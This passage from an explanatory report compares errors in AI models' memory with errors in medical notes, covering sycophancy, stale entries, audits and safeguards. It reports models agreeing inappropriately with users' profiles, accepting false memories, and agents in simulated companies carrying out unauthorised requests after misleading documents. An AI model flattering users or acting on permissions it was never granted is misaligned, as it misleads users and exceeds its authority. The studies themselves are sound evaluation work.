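Models may also keep their own first diagnosis, but the evidence for this is less clear. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that models had not fully corrected 212 of 323 wrong or incomplete first diagnoses (65.6%) by the third round of information, which the paper calls anchoring. But about half of the diagnoses that were correct in the first round became wrong or incomplete by the third, so the models were not simply keeping their first answers. Later rounds required more specific diagnoses, which probably explains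 much of both results.

A model that sees a doctor's opinion first may not be much use as a second opinion. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, studied doctors who worked with an AI system on diagnoses. According to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI went second, but in 3% when it went first. The researchers had told the AI to reason independently. This was a later analysis of 58 cases, and agreement isn't an error if the doctor was right, but the size of the difference suggests that the doctor's diagnoses influenced the AI's output.

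In the two most comparable experiments, doctors and a model accepted wrong answers at similar rates, but this doesn't show that doctors and models are equally suggestible. The Dutch residents who judged written cases accepted about 41% of the wrong suggestions, while GPT-5.4 chose 49% of the wrong answers that Linzmayer and Elhadad asserted. Both the residents and the model had the relevant facts in writing, next to an unsupported answer. But the residents were short of time and only had to agree or disagree, whereas the model answered different questions by choosing from a list. The heart attack simulation is even harder to compare, because the students had to ask for the facts themselves.

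### Agreeing with the user

Even accurate entries can make an assistant's answers worse. An assistant that has access to a user's views and background may agree more often when the user is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test of 14 models in which putting a profile that matched the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points.

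The effect was weaker when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the question. Past conversation with no profile had an effect of only about 2 points. The profiles were artificial and designed to be relevant, so a real assistant with a few scattered facts about its user might be affected less.

An earlier paper, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), also associates memory profiles with more agreement, although not in every model. Profiles did not have this effect on Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was bad at writing them.

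But *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found little evidence that personalisation makes models agree more often with users' wrong answers to exam questions. It made no significant difference for eight of nine models in philosophy and seven of nine in law. Personalised models did offer more emotional validation in open-ended conversations.

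One explanation is that exam questions have a definite answer, so the user's views have less influence. The exam tests may also have been too small to detect a 7-point effect in a single model. Either way, a user's mistaken claim in the current message probably matters more than the stored profile. In the exam tests, such claims significantly lowered accuracy with or without personalisation.

An assistant can also agree that it remembers something it never stored. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, includes questions about plausible but false memories to see whether the assistant rejects them. If the assistant accepts a false memory and the system then saves the conversation, that memory could become a stored entry.

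Even an accurate profile can encourage agreement, so deleting false entries would not prevent this. Similarly, the nurses' mentions of heart failure were accurate but seemed to narrow physicians' attention.

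## What happens as an assistant's memory grows and ages?

Repeated or outdated entries in an assistant's memory usually do more harm than length alone. In one experiment, eight extra copies of a user's old history made an agent much less likely to follow a newer preference, while eight unrelated entries did less harm. Outdated facts are hardest to handle when the user never mentions that anything has changed.

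In a hospital, note bloat means clinicians have to search through too much text. As an assistant's memory grows, the model might receive too much text at once, or the memory search might select entries that are irrelevant to the request or no longer true.

### Does more text make a model less accurate?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts and the question in short maths, coding and exam problems. They asked each model to recite the problem to check that it could still find it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

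Results for larger models were mixed. With 30,000 blank spaces in place of the essays, GPT-4o lost 1 percentage point on the exam problems and 7 on maths, while Google's Gemini gained 6 on maths. Claude 3.5 fell from 82% to about 15% on the exam problems. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude probably often failed to give a usable answer.

Blank space may also be a poor substitute for ordinary text. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) found that 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered a small model's exam score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

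Liu argues that competing statements cause most of the errors when a model looks up a fact. The main test placed a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among up to 32,000 tokens of other text. When that text was neutral, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time. Accuracy fell to 11–21% when the text consisted of similar sentences, some of which gave the river a different code. But nothing in those sentences indicated which code was correct, so accuracy was bound to fall. The more useful result is that even a very small model can find one fact in a lot of neutral text.

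Newer models do this at much greater lengths. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. At 512,000 tokens, the leading models found stated facts almost perfectly, but did much worse when they had to work out the current state from a long series of changes, such as how many coins were in each pile after many moves. On some of these tasks they did no better than simple guessing strategies. The researchers told the models not to use code, which would have made counting coins easy, so an agent with the right tools might do better.

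This matters for memories that keep a log of changes without recording the result. If a user has moved a meeting nine times, the model has to find the last move and check that nothing later cancelled it. A single entry with the meeting's current time would be easier to use, as long as it is correct.

Long inputs can also lead models to invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that all 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens were less accurate at the longer length. One of them, GLM 4.5 Air, made up answers about things that weren't in the documents 3.4% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% of the time at 128,000.

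Many assistants avoid most of this problem by loading only part of their memory. For example, Claude Code reads the start of an index, and many other systems retrieve perhaps five to twenty entries. Those systems' accuracy then depends on whether the search finds the right entries.

### When the search finds the wrong entries

In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the sessions needed to answer each question and added up to 400 irrelevant ones. An answer counted only if it was correct and the agent had searched its memory no more than twice. With the memory system HippoRAG, the success rate fell by 16 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. With another system, LiCoMemory, the two larger models lost at most 1.3 points. So a growing memory doesn't have to become less reliable, although the smallest model did badly with LiCoMemory from the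 start.

Some agents also searched too much. With Mem0 and all 400 sessions added, the two larger models went over the limit on about 80% of questions. They may have reached the right answer eventually, but a user would have had to wait and pay for the extra searches.

The closest experiment to note bloat comes from Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*. They built 50 travel-planning cases in which newer information had replaced an older state, such as a preference. They then added eight entries of various kinds and measured how often the agent followed the update. The agent saw only the top three search results.

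| Eight added entries | Update followed, word-matching search | Update followed, meaning-based search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Unrelated | 82% | 66% |
| Repeats of the old history | 50% | 38% |
| Conflicting values for the same item | 34% | 40% |

With word matching, repeats lowered the rate by 32 points more than unrelated entries did (95% confidence interval 20 to 46). Most of this came from the search. After the repeats, the update appeared in the top three in 66% of cases, and the agent followed it in 75.8% of those:

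0.66 × 0.758 ≈ 0.50

With unrelated entries, the update was always in the top three, and the agent followed it 82% of the time. The copies therefore did most of their harm by taking up the top three places, though the agent was also slightly less likely to follow an update it saw. The single correction in the "PE" record had the same problem. Merging duplicates would free up places, but consolidation has its own risks.

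The total number of entries mattered less. When Ding and colleagues added irrelevant entries to grow the memory from 3 to 135, the rate at which the agent followed the update fell unevenly from 51.0% to 45.5%. This fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that an agent could lose most of its rarely used records with little effect.

Irrelevant entries can also spoil an answer without making it false. *OP-Bench* includes questions unrelated to the user's stored interests and scores how well the assistant avoids mentioning those interests. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100. It scored 77.6 with a simple search over past conversations, 48.2 with Mem0 and 38.0 with MemU, which builds a more elaborate picture of the user.

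A model without memory has no personal details to mention, so its near-perfect score is less informative than the differences between the memory systems. These systems tended to return entries even when none was relevant, and the models then gave each word of those entries more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Across the whole test, memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%. Over half of the test measures how similar an assistant's answers are to one another, so these percentages aren't the share of answers that would bother a user.

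Some of these mentions could be embarrassing. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the example of a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's earlier interest in facial surgery. The entry may be accurate, but a colleague helping to book the hotel might see it.

### Does the assistant use the newest value?

Most tests of outdated facts are based on the knowledge-update task in LongMemEval, a benchmark by Di Wu and colleagues (2025). A user mentions a fact in one conversation and updates it in a later one, and the assistant has to answer with the updated fact. According to *MoM* (2026), the commonly used version has 500 questions, 78 of them about updates, and each question comes with about 48 past sessions.

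The best scores are now high. *Eywa* (2026) reports 96.2% on the update questions (75 of 78). On all 500 questions, *LYCHEEMEMORY V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.2%, and *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% with a model that runs on the user's own computer.

These figures depend a lot on the model and the test set-up. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system got 58.0% of all questions right with one model and 65.6% with another. The second model got 66.6% right when it read the whole history without a memory system.

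The grading is also lenient. The grader's instructions, reproduced in *HEAMS* (2026), accept an answer that repeats old information as long as it also gives the updated answer. That is reasonable for "You moved from Boston to Denver", but a correct answer therefore doesn't show that the system has stopped using the old value elsewhere. *MemStrata* warns against taking its own score as proof that errors from outdated facts are gone.

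*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this more directly with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as cyclist Peter Sagan's team. If the memory contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", both match a question about his current team equally well. On the 468 facts reserved for the final test, a search by meaning put an outdated version first 53% of the time.

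Adding the year solved most of the problem. The table shows how often two models gave the current value.

| Entries given to the model | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new versions, no dates, newest first | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| The same entries with the year | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Newest version only, no dates | 98.3% | 97.9% |

Without dates, Qwen may have treated the last version in the list as the newest. In a similar comparison, moving newer entries to the top made its answers 23 points worse than with an ordinary search, but reversing the order of the results made them 14 points better.

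Keeping only the newest version works just as well and cuts the number of entries from 995 to 464. But the system first has to recognise that two statements are about the same fact. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", a system that overwrote similar entries put the current value first only 51% of the time, compared with 86% when every statement used the full name. Overwriting can also delete good entries. In Murshed's test of another method, a smaller model deleted facts unrelated to the new information, and for 13% of the facts no version appeared in the results.

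A system can instead mark an old entry as outdated, as Zep does, but its search then has to use the mark. The default search in Graphiti, a memory system of this design, did not use these marks and ranked the current value first 35% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to use them, the figure rose to 83%.

### Changes that nobody announces

People often don't tell an assistant that an old fact no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should infer it.

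They wrote 400 such scenarios and asked three questions about each. One was whether the old fact still held, one assumed that it did (such as a request for a bike maintenance plan), and one was a request for help that depended on the new situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% correct overall, while GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. Most of the memory systems scored below 10%, though they used the older GPT-4o-mini.

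The model did not always act on a change it recognised. In the simpler scenarios, where both statements concerned the same thing, Gemini passed 92% of the direct questions but only 30% of those that took the old fact for granted. Better search wouldn't fix this by itself. The LightMem system retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but in 99% of those cases the answer still failed.

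Some of the paper's scenarios may be too demanding. In one, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot in relentless dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that they have moved. But the user could just be on holiday, so asking would be safer than quietly deleting "lives in Portland".

### Pregnant in March, training in December

Suppose a user lets her assistant store health information. On 10 March she mentions that she is pregnant but doesn't say how far along. She says nothing more about the pregnancy, and on 10 December she asks for a training plan.

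This is harder than either test above because the only evidence against the entry is the time that has passed. There is no newer value or later clue, such as a broken leg. Doctors date a pregnancy from the last period and expect it to last about 40 weeks. If she was only 4 weeks pregnant on 10 March, the baby was due around 17 November and would very likely have arrived by 1 December. If she was close to giving birth in March, the baby is now almost nine months old. She may also have lost the pregnancy, or be pregnant again. A sensible plan would be quite different in each case.

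| What the memory contains | Likely response on 10 December | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "User is pregnant" | A plan for pregnancy | No extra storage, but the error can last indefinitely |
| "10 March: user says she is pregnant" | A question about what has changed, if the model compares the dates | A few more words per entry, and sometimes a question |
| The dated entry, deleted on 1 December | An ordinary plan, possibly days after a birth | Someone has to choose the date, and the history is gone |
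| The dated entry, marked "past, ask first" on 1 December | A question about her health and recovery | More storage, a rule for each type of fact, and a question |

Dating entries adds few tokens. At ten tokens each, dates would add 3,000 tokens if the assistant loaded all 300 entries, and 100 if it retrieved ten. Murshed's results suggest that models use dates well to choose between two versions of a fact. When there is only one version, though, the model has to check on its own initiative whether it could still be true.

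The date also has to be the right one. *RaMem* (Yang, Kan and colleagues, 2026) stores the time of an event separately from the time of the conversation about it. If a system rewrote the pregnancy entry in September and kept only the date of the rewrite, an ongoing pregnancy in December would look plausible. The due date would be the most useful date here, and the assistant could have asked for it in March.

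An expiry rule works only if its time limit suits the fact. A general 90-day limit would remove the entry on 8 June, when she might be 17 weeks pregnant, so she could get a plan that ignored the pregnancy. A limit of 40 weeks from the day of the entry would keep it active until 15 December, so it would still be active at the time of this request. Facts such as a home address have no natural expiry date.

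Even a well-timed rule shouldn't delete the entry, because a recent birth matters for the plan. *PACMI* (2026) tests memory systems on questions about both the past and the present, and a system that deletes expired facts would have trouble with those about the past. *PACMI* also covers entries that depend on other entries. In the spring, the assistant might have stored "prefers low-impact exercise" because of the pregnancy. If the system retired only the pregnancy entry, the exercise entry could still shape the December plan, and nothing in it would link it to the pregnancy.

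The best option for a health fact like this therefore seems to be marking the entry as past and asking her before using it. The question should be neutral in case she lost the pregnancy, such as whether anything about her health has changed since the spring. For trivial facts, a date is probably enough, since repeated questions about old restaurant preferences would soon become annoying.

### Where the comparison with hospital notes fails

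A tired clinician may skim the last pages of a long record, but a model can read all of it in seconds. Its problems with long inputs come more from combining many changes than from fatigue. An assistant can also keep unused entries out of view, while everyone who opens a hospital note sees the text copied into it. The number of entries alone is therefore less of a reason to tidy up an assistant's memory than a hospital record.

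On the other hand, a reader of a bloated note can see the clutter and may notice that the same examination appears word for word six days in a row. An assistant's user usually sees only the answer. If the hotel recommendation mentions facial surgery, the user at least finds out that the entry exists and can delete it. But a gentle training plan in December might just look cautious, and the user could follow it for weeks without realising that the assistant wrote it for a pregnant woman.

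## How can errors in an assistant's memory be found?

An auditor can compare a random sample of memory entries with the conversations they came from, much as a reviewer checks a medical note against orders and test results. In the closest published example, about 9% of ChatGPT's saved memories were rated as having weak or no support. Tracing a wrong answer to the step that caused it is harder. The best automatic method found that step in fewer than half of cases. Users can catch errors that neither approach can, but there is little evidence on how often they check their saved memories.

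### A chart review for memory

The intensive-care chart review in Portland offers a model. An auditor would draw entries at random, find the source record for each, and have two reviewers independently decide whether the entry is right. They would then classify each error and rate the harm it could do, a step the Portland study left out. Here is how a few invented cases might look:

| Memory entry | Source record | Finding | Possible harm |
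|---|---|---|---|
| "User takes warfarin" | "My father takes warfarin" | Commission | High: wrong advice about the user's own medicines |
| "Trip to Lisbon in May" | A later chat moves the trip to June | Temporal | Moderate: bookings for the wrong month |
| None | "I can't eat gluten, so keep that in mind" | Omission | High: unsafe recipes |

A sample of entries would never include the gluten case, because the memory has no entry for it. To find omissions, the auditor also has to sample conversations. The reviewers should list the facts worth keeping before they see the memory, so that what the system stored doesn't influence their list. Comparing the list with the memory then gives the share of facts missed. This shouldn't be added to the share of entries that are wrong, because the two have different denominators.

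Some gaps are deliberate, since the user may have switched off storage of health topics or asked the assistant to forget something. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases in which people wanted an assistant to forget something they had told it, and sorted the information into 15 categories. These included emotionally vulnerable experiences, which ordinary lists of sensitive data don't cover.

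Temporal errors are the hardest to count. If a user mentions a pregnancy in March and never brings it up again, the chats will still support the memory entry in December, when the pregnancy would be over. An audit that checks memory against conversations therefore gives only a minimum count of temporal errors. The Portland reviewer had a similar problem with physical examinations.

### 2,050 real memories

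*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to such an audit. Eighty ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, donated their chat histories, and 65 of them had a total of 2,050 saved memories. GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted.

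The last two groups make up the 9%, but not all the memories in them were errors. Some came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. For example, ChatGPT had probably taken one user's name from a file attached to a request for a cover letter. Another user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". GPT-4o rated this memory as weakly supported, though it is probably true.

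The audit could also have missed errors, because the history GPT-4o used as evidence included the user's earlier memories. A false memory could therefore count as support for a later one that repeated it. Under the same method, every copy of "PE" after the first would have counted as supported.

The paper's abstract instead emphasises that 84% of memories were "directly grounded" in what users wrote. That figure comes from matching words, so a mistaken memory such as "User takes warfarin" would score quite well against "My father takes warfarin".

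About 9% of the 22,971 user messages in the conversations the researchers studied led to a memory. The researchers did not check whether any of the other messages should have led to one.

### What 24 errors in 200 would mean

Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of 200 entries and finds 24 wrong, or 12%. Another sample would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion, is:

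(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.12, *n* is 200, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(0.1296 ± 0.0460) / 1.0192 ≈ 8% to 17%

The Wilson interval also works when errors are rare. If the auditor found none in 200, the simplest formula would give a range of 0% to 0%, while Wilson's would give 0% to 1.9%.

A sample of 200 entries can easily miss rare but dangerous errors. If 1 entry in 500 could seriously hurt someone, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%. It would make sense to check health facts and permissions separately, in larger samples.

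If 12% of entries are wrong, the share of users affected depends on how the errors are distributed. The users in the ChatGPT study who had any memories had about 32 each. Suppose every user has 30 entries, and each entry independently has a 12% chance of being wrong. Then 1 − 0.88³⁰, or about 98% of users, have at least one wrong entry. If instead all the errors belong to users whose entries are all wrong, only 12% of users are affected. Such clustering also makes the interval too narrow if the auditor samples many entries from each of a few users.

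The share of wrong entries in an assistant's memory can differ from the share of wrong answers it gives. The assistant may never retrieve a wrong entry, or it may use one every day. It can also give a bad answer when the memory is right. *MemFail* (2026) gives the example of Amara, who writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The memory contained this condition, but the search returned an entry that mentioned only "certain visits to places". When the assistant was asked whether she would write from a distant resort, it answered "maybe" instead of no.

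Failures like this may be more common than bad entries. *MemDoctor* (2026) traced the failures of a system built on a small model that handles images and text. It attributed 18% to writing entries, 10% to updating them and 34% to retrieval, which leaves 38% for the answer itself. Perfect entries would have prevented only about a quarter of that system's failures.

### Tracing a wrong answer

An audit can also start from a wrong answer and trace it back to where the mistake began. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MEMTRACE*, built a tool for this. They added recording commands to the code of four memory systems, so that each run produced a map of every operation with its inputs and outputs.

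Suppose a user's father has switched from warfarin to apixaban, but when the user asks which painkillers are safe for him, the assistant answers as if he still took warfarin. MemTrace searches the original messages using both the question and the correct answer, and finds the one about the switch. A language model then inspects the operation that read this message. If that operation extracted a correct entry, the model follows the entry to the next operation, such as an update that may have discarded it. If the entry remained in memory, the fault may lie in retrieval or in how the assistant used the entry.

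The aim is to find the earliest mistake that mattered, meaning one whose correction would have led to the right answer if every later step had also worked. To test the tool, the researchers labelled 160 failures by hand, 40 from each system. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

| Method | Type of error identified | Faulty operation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log as one long text | 51.9% | 18.8% |
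| Follow the map from the source message (MemTrace) | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Search the operations by keyword (a variant) | 53.8% | 46.3% |

The map hardly helped with identifying the type of error, where the methods differed by about four cases. It helped much more with finding the exact operation that caused the error. The variant was even better at finding the operation and used about a sixth as much text, but it tended to pick operations at the end of the process. The full tool was better where mistakes often began early, as in Mem0, where it found the faulty operation 59% of the time. It did so only 7.5% of the time in EverMemOS, which has a more complicated search.

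Even imperfect tracing can be useful. Deng and colleagues used it to choose which of Mem0's instructions to rewrite, and Mem0's score on a set of test questions rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When they rewrote instructions without tracing, the score fell to 44.7%.

The tool also showed that Mem0 sometimes changed an entry's date during an update without changing its content. This would make an old fact look recent, and someone reading the memory could easily miss the error.

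However, MemTrace needs a known correct answer, which nobody has in ordinary use until a user complains. The researchers also excluded questions that couldn't be answered from the conversations, so the results don't cover cases where an assistant "remembers" something the user never mentioned.

### What the logs have to keep

Most systems would need better logs for this kind of tracing. For each answer, an investigator needs:

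- the original messages, with their dates;
- every version of each entry, including those the system overwrote or deleted;
- the inputs and outputs of each operation that created or changed an entry;
- the entries that the system retrieved, and the text that the model finally received.

An investigator who finds "Father takes warfarin" needs old versions of the memory to tell whether the system never stored the switch to apixaban or stored it and later lost it. The investigator also needs a record of retrieval to tell whether the answering model received the right entry but didn't use it, or never received it.

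When Deng and colleagues gave MemTrace the exact original messages that contained the answer, it found the faulty operation in 54% of cases instead of 44%, excluding the system that kept the whole conversation in context. Adding a short description of how the memory system worked raised this to 58%.

Developers who run their own agents can record all of this, but outsiders who study a commercial assistant usually can't. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, so those logs could be gone by the time a user notices a problem. Organisations that use Claude can export their members' chats and memory entries together, which is enough for a sampling audit. But Anthropic does not log members' edits to their memory, so an auditor may not be able to tell whether Claude or the member introduced an error.

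### What users can see, and whether they look

The user is often the best judge of whether an entry is correct, as patients are for parts of their medical notes. Only the user knows, for example, whether they like Nirvana or have had their baby. But users have to see a mistake before they can correct it.

Errors in Claude's memory are fairly easy to find because users can open every topic, and if they allow it to store sensitive subjects, a notice appears each time it saves one. ChatGPT's summary is incomplete, so a user whose allergy is missing from it can't tell whether the allergy is gone from ChatGPT's memory or just left out of the summary. Google also offers a memory summary for Gemini. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy audit of commercial agents, warns that these agents can store more about users than users can see.

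Errors are harder to find when an assistant searches old chats, because there is no short list of facts to check. A user may learn that the assistant relied on an outdated remark only if it cites the chat. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option can also mislead a user who wants to correct something, because it makes the assistant less likely to bring up the information but leaves the original source in place.

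There is little evidence on whether users check what an assistant has stored about them. In the study by Dash and colleagues, 25 of the 80 participants had asked ChatGPT at least once to remember or forget something, and only 4% of memories followed such a request. But the chat histories don't show how often people opened the settings page to read or edit their stored memories.

Xu and colleagues cite research in which users only partly understood what assistants remember and were often surprised by it. This suggests that many users don't check, though those who do may be surprised too. Some people also have mixed feelings about how much they want to see. In a small interview study, *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), five participants discussed having a visible record of what the assistant stores. But one of them said that sometimes "the less I know, the better", and thought that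 controls over what carries across sessions would probably be overwhelming.

A useful experiment would be to show users ten of their own memory entries, chosen at random, and ask them to mark any that are wrong or out of date. This would measure accuracy as users judge it, and comparing the results with their earlier edits would show how many errors they had missed.

### The privacy cost

An auditor can't check an entry without the conversation behind it, which is often more private than the entry. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model classified 21.3% of the conversations as containing personal health data and 3.6% as posing a high or extreme privacy risk. At that rate, an auditor who read 200 conversations would see health data in about 43.

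Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's memory sometimes recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis. An audit that skipped health conversations to protect privacy would miss such errors, which may be among the most important.

Removing names is only a partial solution because it can hide errors. Before the analysis, software replaced names and places in the donated chats with general labels such as "[PERSON]". An auditor who saw only those labels couldn't tell that a system had stored "Mark" when the user wrote "Joseph", or had recorded the wrong city for the user.

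Keeping conversations for later audits also conflicts with a user's wish to delete them. One compromise is to audit only volunteers' chats and delete the copies soon afterwards, but volunteers may use their assistants differently from other users. The conversations can contain information about people who never agreed to the audit, such as the father who takes warfarin. Deng and colleagues avoided the problem by using artificial conversations, and they recommend consent, restricted access and secure storage for anyone who traces real ones.

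### One model judging another

A language model could compare memory entries with the original chats, so no employee would have to read them, and it could check far more entries than a person. Language models judge answers well when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *EverMemOS* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with human raters more than 98% of the time on answers to 50 questions. But a model checking memory entries would have to interpret a long conversation without an answer key.

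These judges can miss omissions and errors about time, which a memory audit also has to catch. In *REMem* (2026), a judge and a human disagreed on 7 of 100 answers. The judge had accepted five of those despite incomplete lists or mistakes about time. *A-TMA* (2026) reports that disagreements were most common over relative dates and answers that left out a necessary qualifier. In *EvalMem* (2026), the disagreements included answers that gave the right value along with outdated details.

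The reference answers in a memory test can also be wrong. Reviewers for *LazyMem* (2026) checked 314 questions from LoCoMo, a widely used test, and found incorrect reference answers for 19 of them.

Other judges raise too many false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, to look for unsafe replies, including those caused by memory. It caught at least 95% of the cases a human had marked, but only 50% to 69% of its warnings were correct.

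A small rate of false alarms can badly distort an audit when errors are rare. Suppose a judge catches 95% of wrong entries and also flags 5% of correct ones. If 12% of entries are wrong, it flags:

0.12 × 0.95 + 0.88 × 0.05 ≈ 15.8%

If only 2% are wrong, it flags 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. An auditor who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct for this:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

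With the 15.8%, this gives (0.158 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 12%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more careful version that allows the judge's accuracy to vary between types of material. Both versions require people to check some entries first to estimate the judge's accuracy.

The judge may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the memory. A model that reads "he's on warfarin" as a statement about the user could misread it again when it checks the entry. This is a particular risk in *MemDoctor*, which uses the same model to build the memory and diagnose its failures. Deng and colleagues reduced the risk by using an Anthropic model to grade answers from an OpenAI model, though models from different companies can still misread the same sentence.

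A sensible approach is to have a model screen all the entries, then have people check those it flags and a random sample of those it passes. With 10,000 entries, 12% of them wrong, the judge in the example would flag 1,580 and pass 8,420, including 60 that are wrong. A sample of 200 passed entries would contain only one or two of these on average. If it contained none, the upper limit of the Wilson interval would still be nearly 160 missed errors.

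## Which remedies from medical records work for an assistant's memory?

The remedies with the best test results go back to the original evidence. Agents that kept logs of past tasks and wrote new guidance for each task did better on average than agents that stored their lessons. Rebuilding a memory from the full history prevented most false permissions. Correcting one false entry may not remove the error, because other entries and old chats may also contain it.

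In the table, "tested" means at least one experiment with AI memory found a benefit. "Plausible" means there is good reason to expect one. "Doubtful" means the remedy would probably do little or cause new errors.

| Remedy | Verdict | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dates on entries | Tested | A few words per entry |
| Sources on entries | Tested for permissions, with serious side effects | Blocked legitimate actions |
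| Rebuilding memory from the history | Tested for permissions | Up to three times as much text to process |
| Storing observations instead of conclusions | Tested for task lessons, plausible for personal facts | Detailed and often private logs |
| Asking the user before a consequential action | Plausible | Interruptions |
| Expiry | Plausible with a limit for each type of fact, doubtful with one limit for everything | Loss of facts that still hold |
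| Limits on what the system stores | Tested for task lessons, doubtful for most personal facts | Omissions |
| Sessions without memory | Plausible as a check, doubtful as a general rule | Loss of useful context |
| Correcting entries derived from an error | Tested in simulations | A record of which entry came from which |

### Dates and sources on entries

Dates are easy to record, and Murshed's experiments showed that models use them well to choose between two versions of a fact. Sources are harder to preserve, because consolidation can remove them. Suppose a colleague tells a purchasing agent, "I think we can spend up to $6,000 with this caterer." If the memory entry becomes "Caterer limit: $6,000", a later reader can't distinguish it from a limit that the finance director set. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls this "authority collapse". As a remedy, it tests a label that records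 how much authority the source had and stays with the entry until the agent acts.

A label helps only if something checks it. Cerruti and colleagues tested two ways of checking labels in their simulated companies, where one model kept a memory of permissions and a second model acted on it.

Under the first safeguard, software deletes a permission unless it cites at least one source and every source it cites is genuine and comes from someone with the right to grant it. Under the second, the model only extracts what changed in each new batch of documents. Ordinary software adds the change to a permanent log and works out the current permissions from that log.

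They also tried two simpler measures. One was an instruction to record only permissions from an authorised approver. The other was to rebuild the whole memory from the full history after every three batches.

| Safeguard | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Source-backed permissions | 23.5% to 7.3% | 93.1% to 53.2% |
| Tracked changes | 23.4% to 9.3% | 93.0% to 68.6% |
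| Instruction to the model | 27.7% to 13.5% | 94.5% to 92.2% |
| Rebuilding from the history | 27.7% to 4.3% | 94.5% to 96.0% |

(The starting figures differ because the first two rows pool all the requests, while the last two average the three fields of purchasing, computer security and finance.)

The first two safeguards prevented many unauthorised actions but blocked even more legitimate ones. With 100 requests of each kind, source-backed permissions would stop about 16 unauthorised actions and block about 40 additional legitimate ones. In most companies, legitimate requests are probably far more common. If they made up 95% of requests, the safeguard would block about 47 legitimate actions for every unauthorised one it stopped. That might be acceptable for large bank transfers if a person could quickly approve the blocked requests, but it would be hard to justify for minor requests such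 as lunch orders.

Under source-backed permissions, the software deleted valid entries that cited a colleague as well as the approver. It also kept some false ones, because an entry can cite the right approver but get the scope wrong or miss a later withdrawal. Tracking changes failed mainly when the model missed a change. If it missed a new permission, the agent refused legitimate requests, and if it missed a withdrawal, the old permission stayed in force. Neither safeguard helped in computer security, and in finance the share of legitimate requests the agent carried out fell to 28% and 24%.

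The instruction worked well in purchasing and finance, but in computer security it nearly doubled unauthorised actions, from 10.5% to 20.4%. The main problem there was that updates failed to save, and the instruction led the model to write more updates with bad formatting, for reasons the researchers don't know.

Rebuilding did best because mistakes in the old memory could not carry over into the new one. But new mistakes can enter soon afterwards. In one small purchasing test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading documents, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. An agent could rebuild its memory just before an important action if it still has the full history.

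### Keep the logs, discard the lessons

A clinician who goes back to the test results doesn't have to rely on a colleague's earlier conclusion. Wang and colleagues designed a similar system for agents, called Anti-Persistence, and tested it in October 2026. The agent keeps logs of what it did and whether it succeeded. For each new task, it can write guidance from the relevant logs, then discard that guidance afterwards.

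It doesn't always write guidance. It chooses among four options:

- read the old logs directly;
- extract useful patterns of action from successful attempts;
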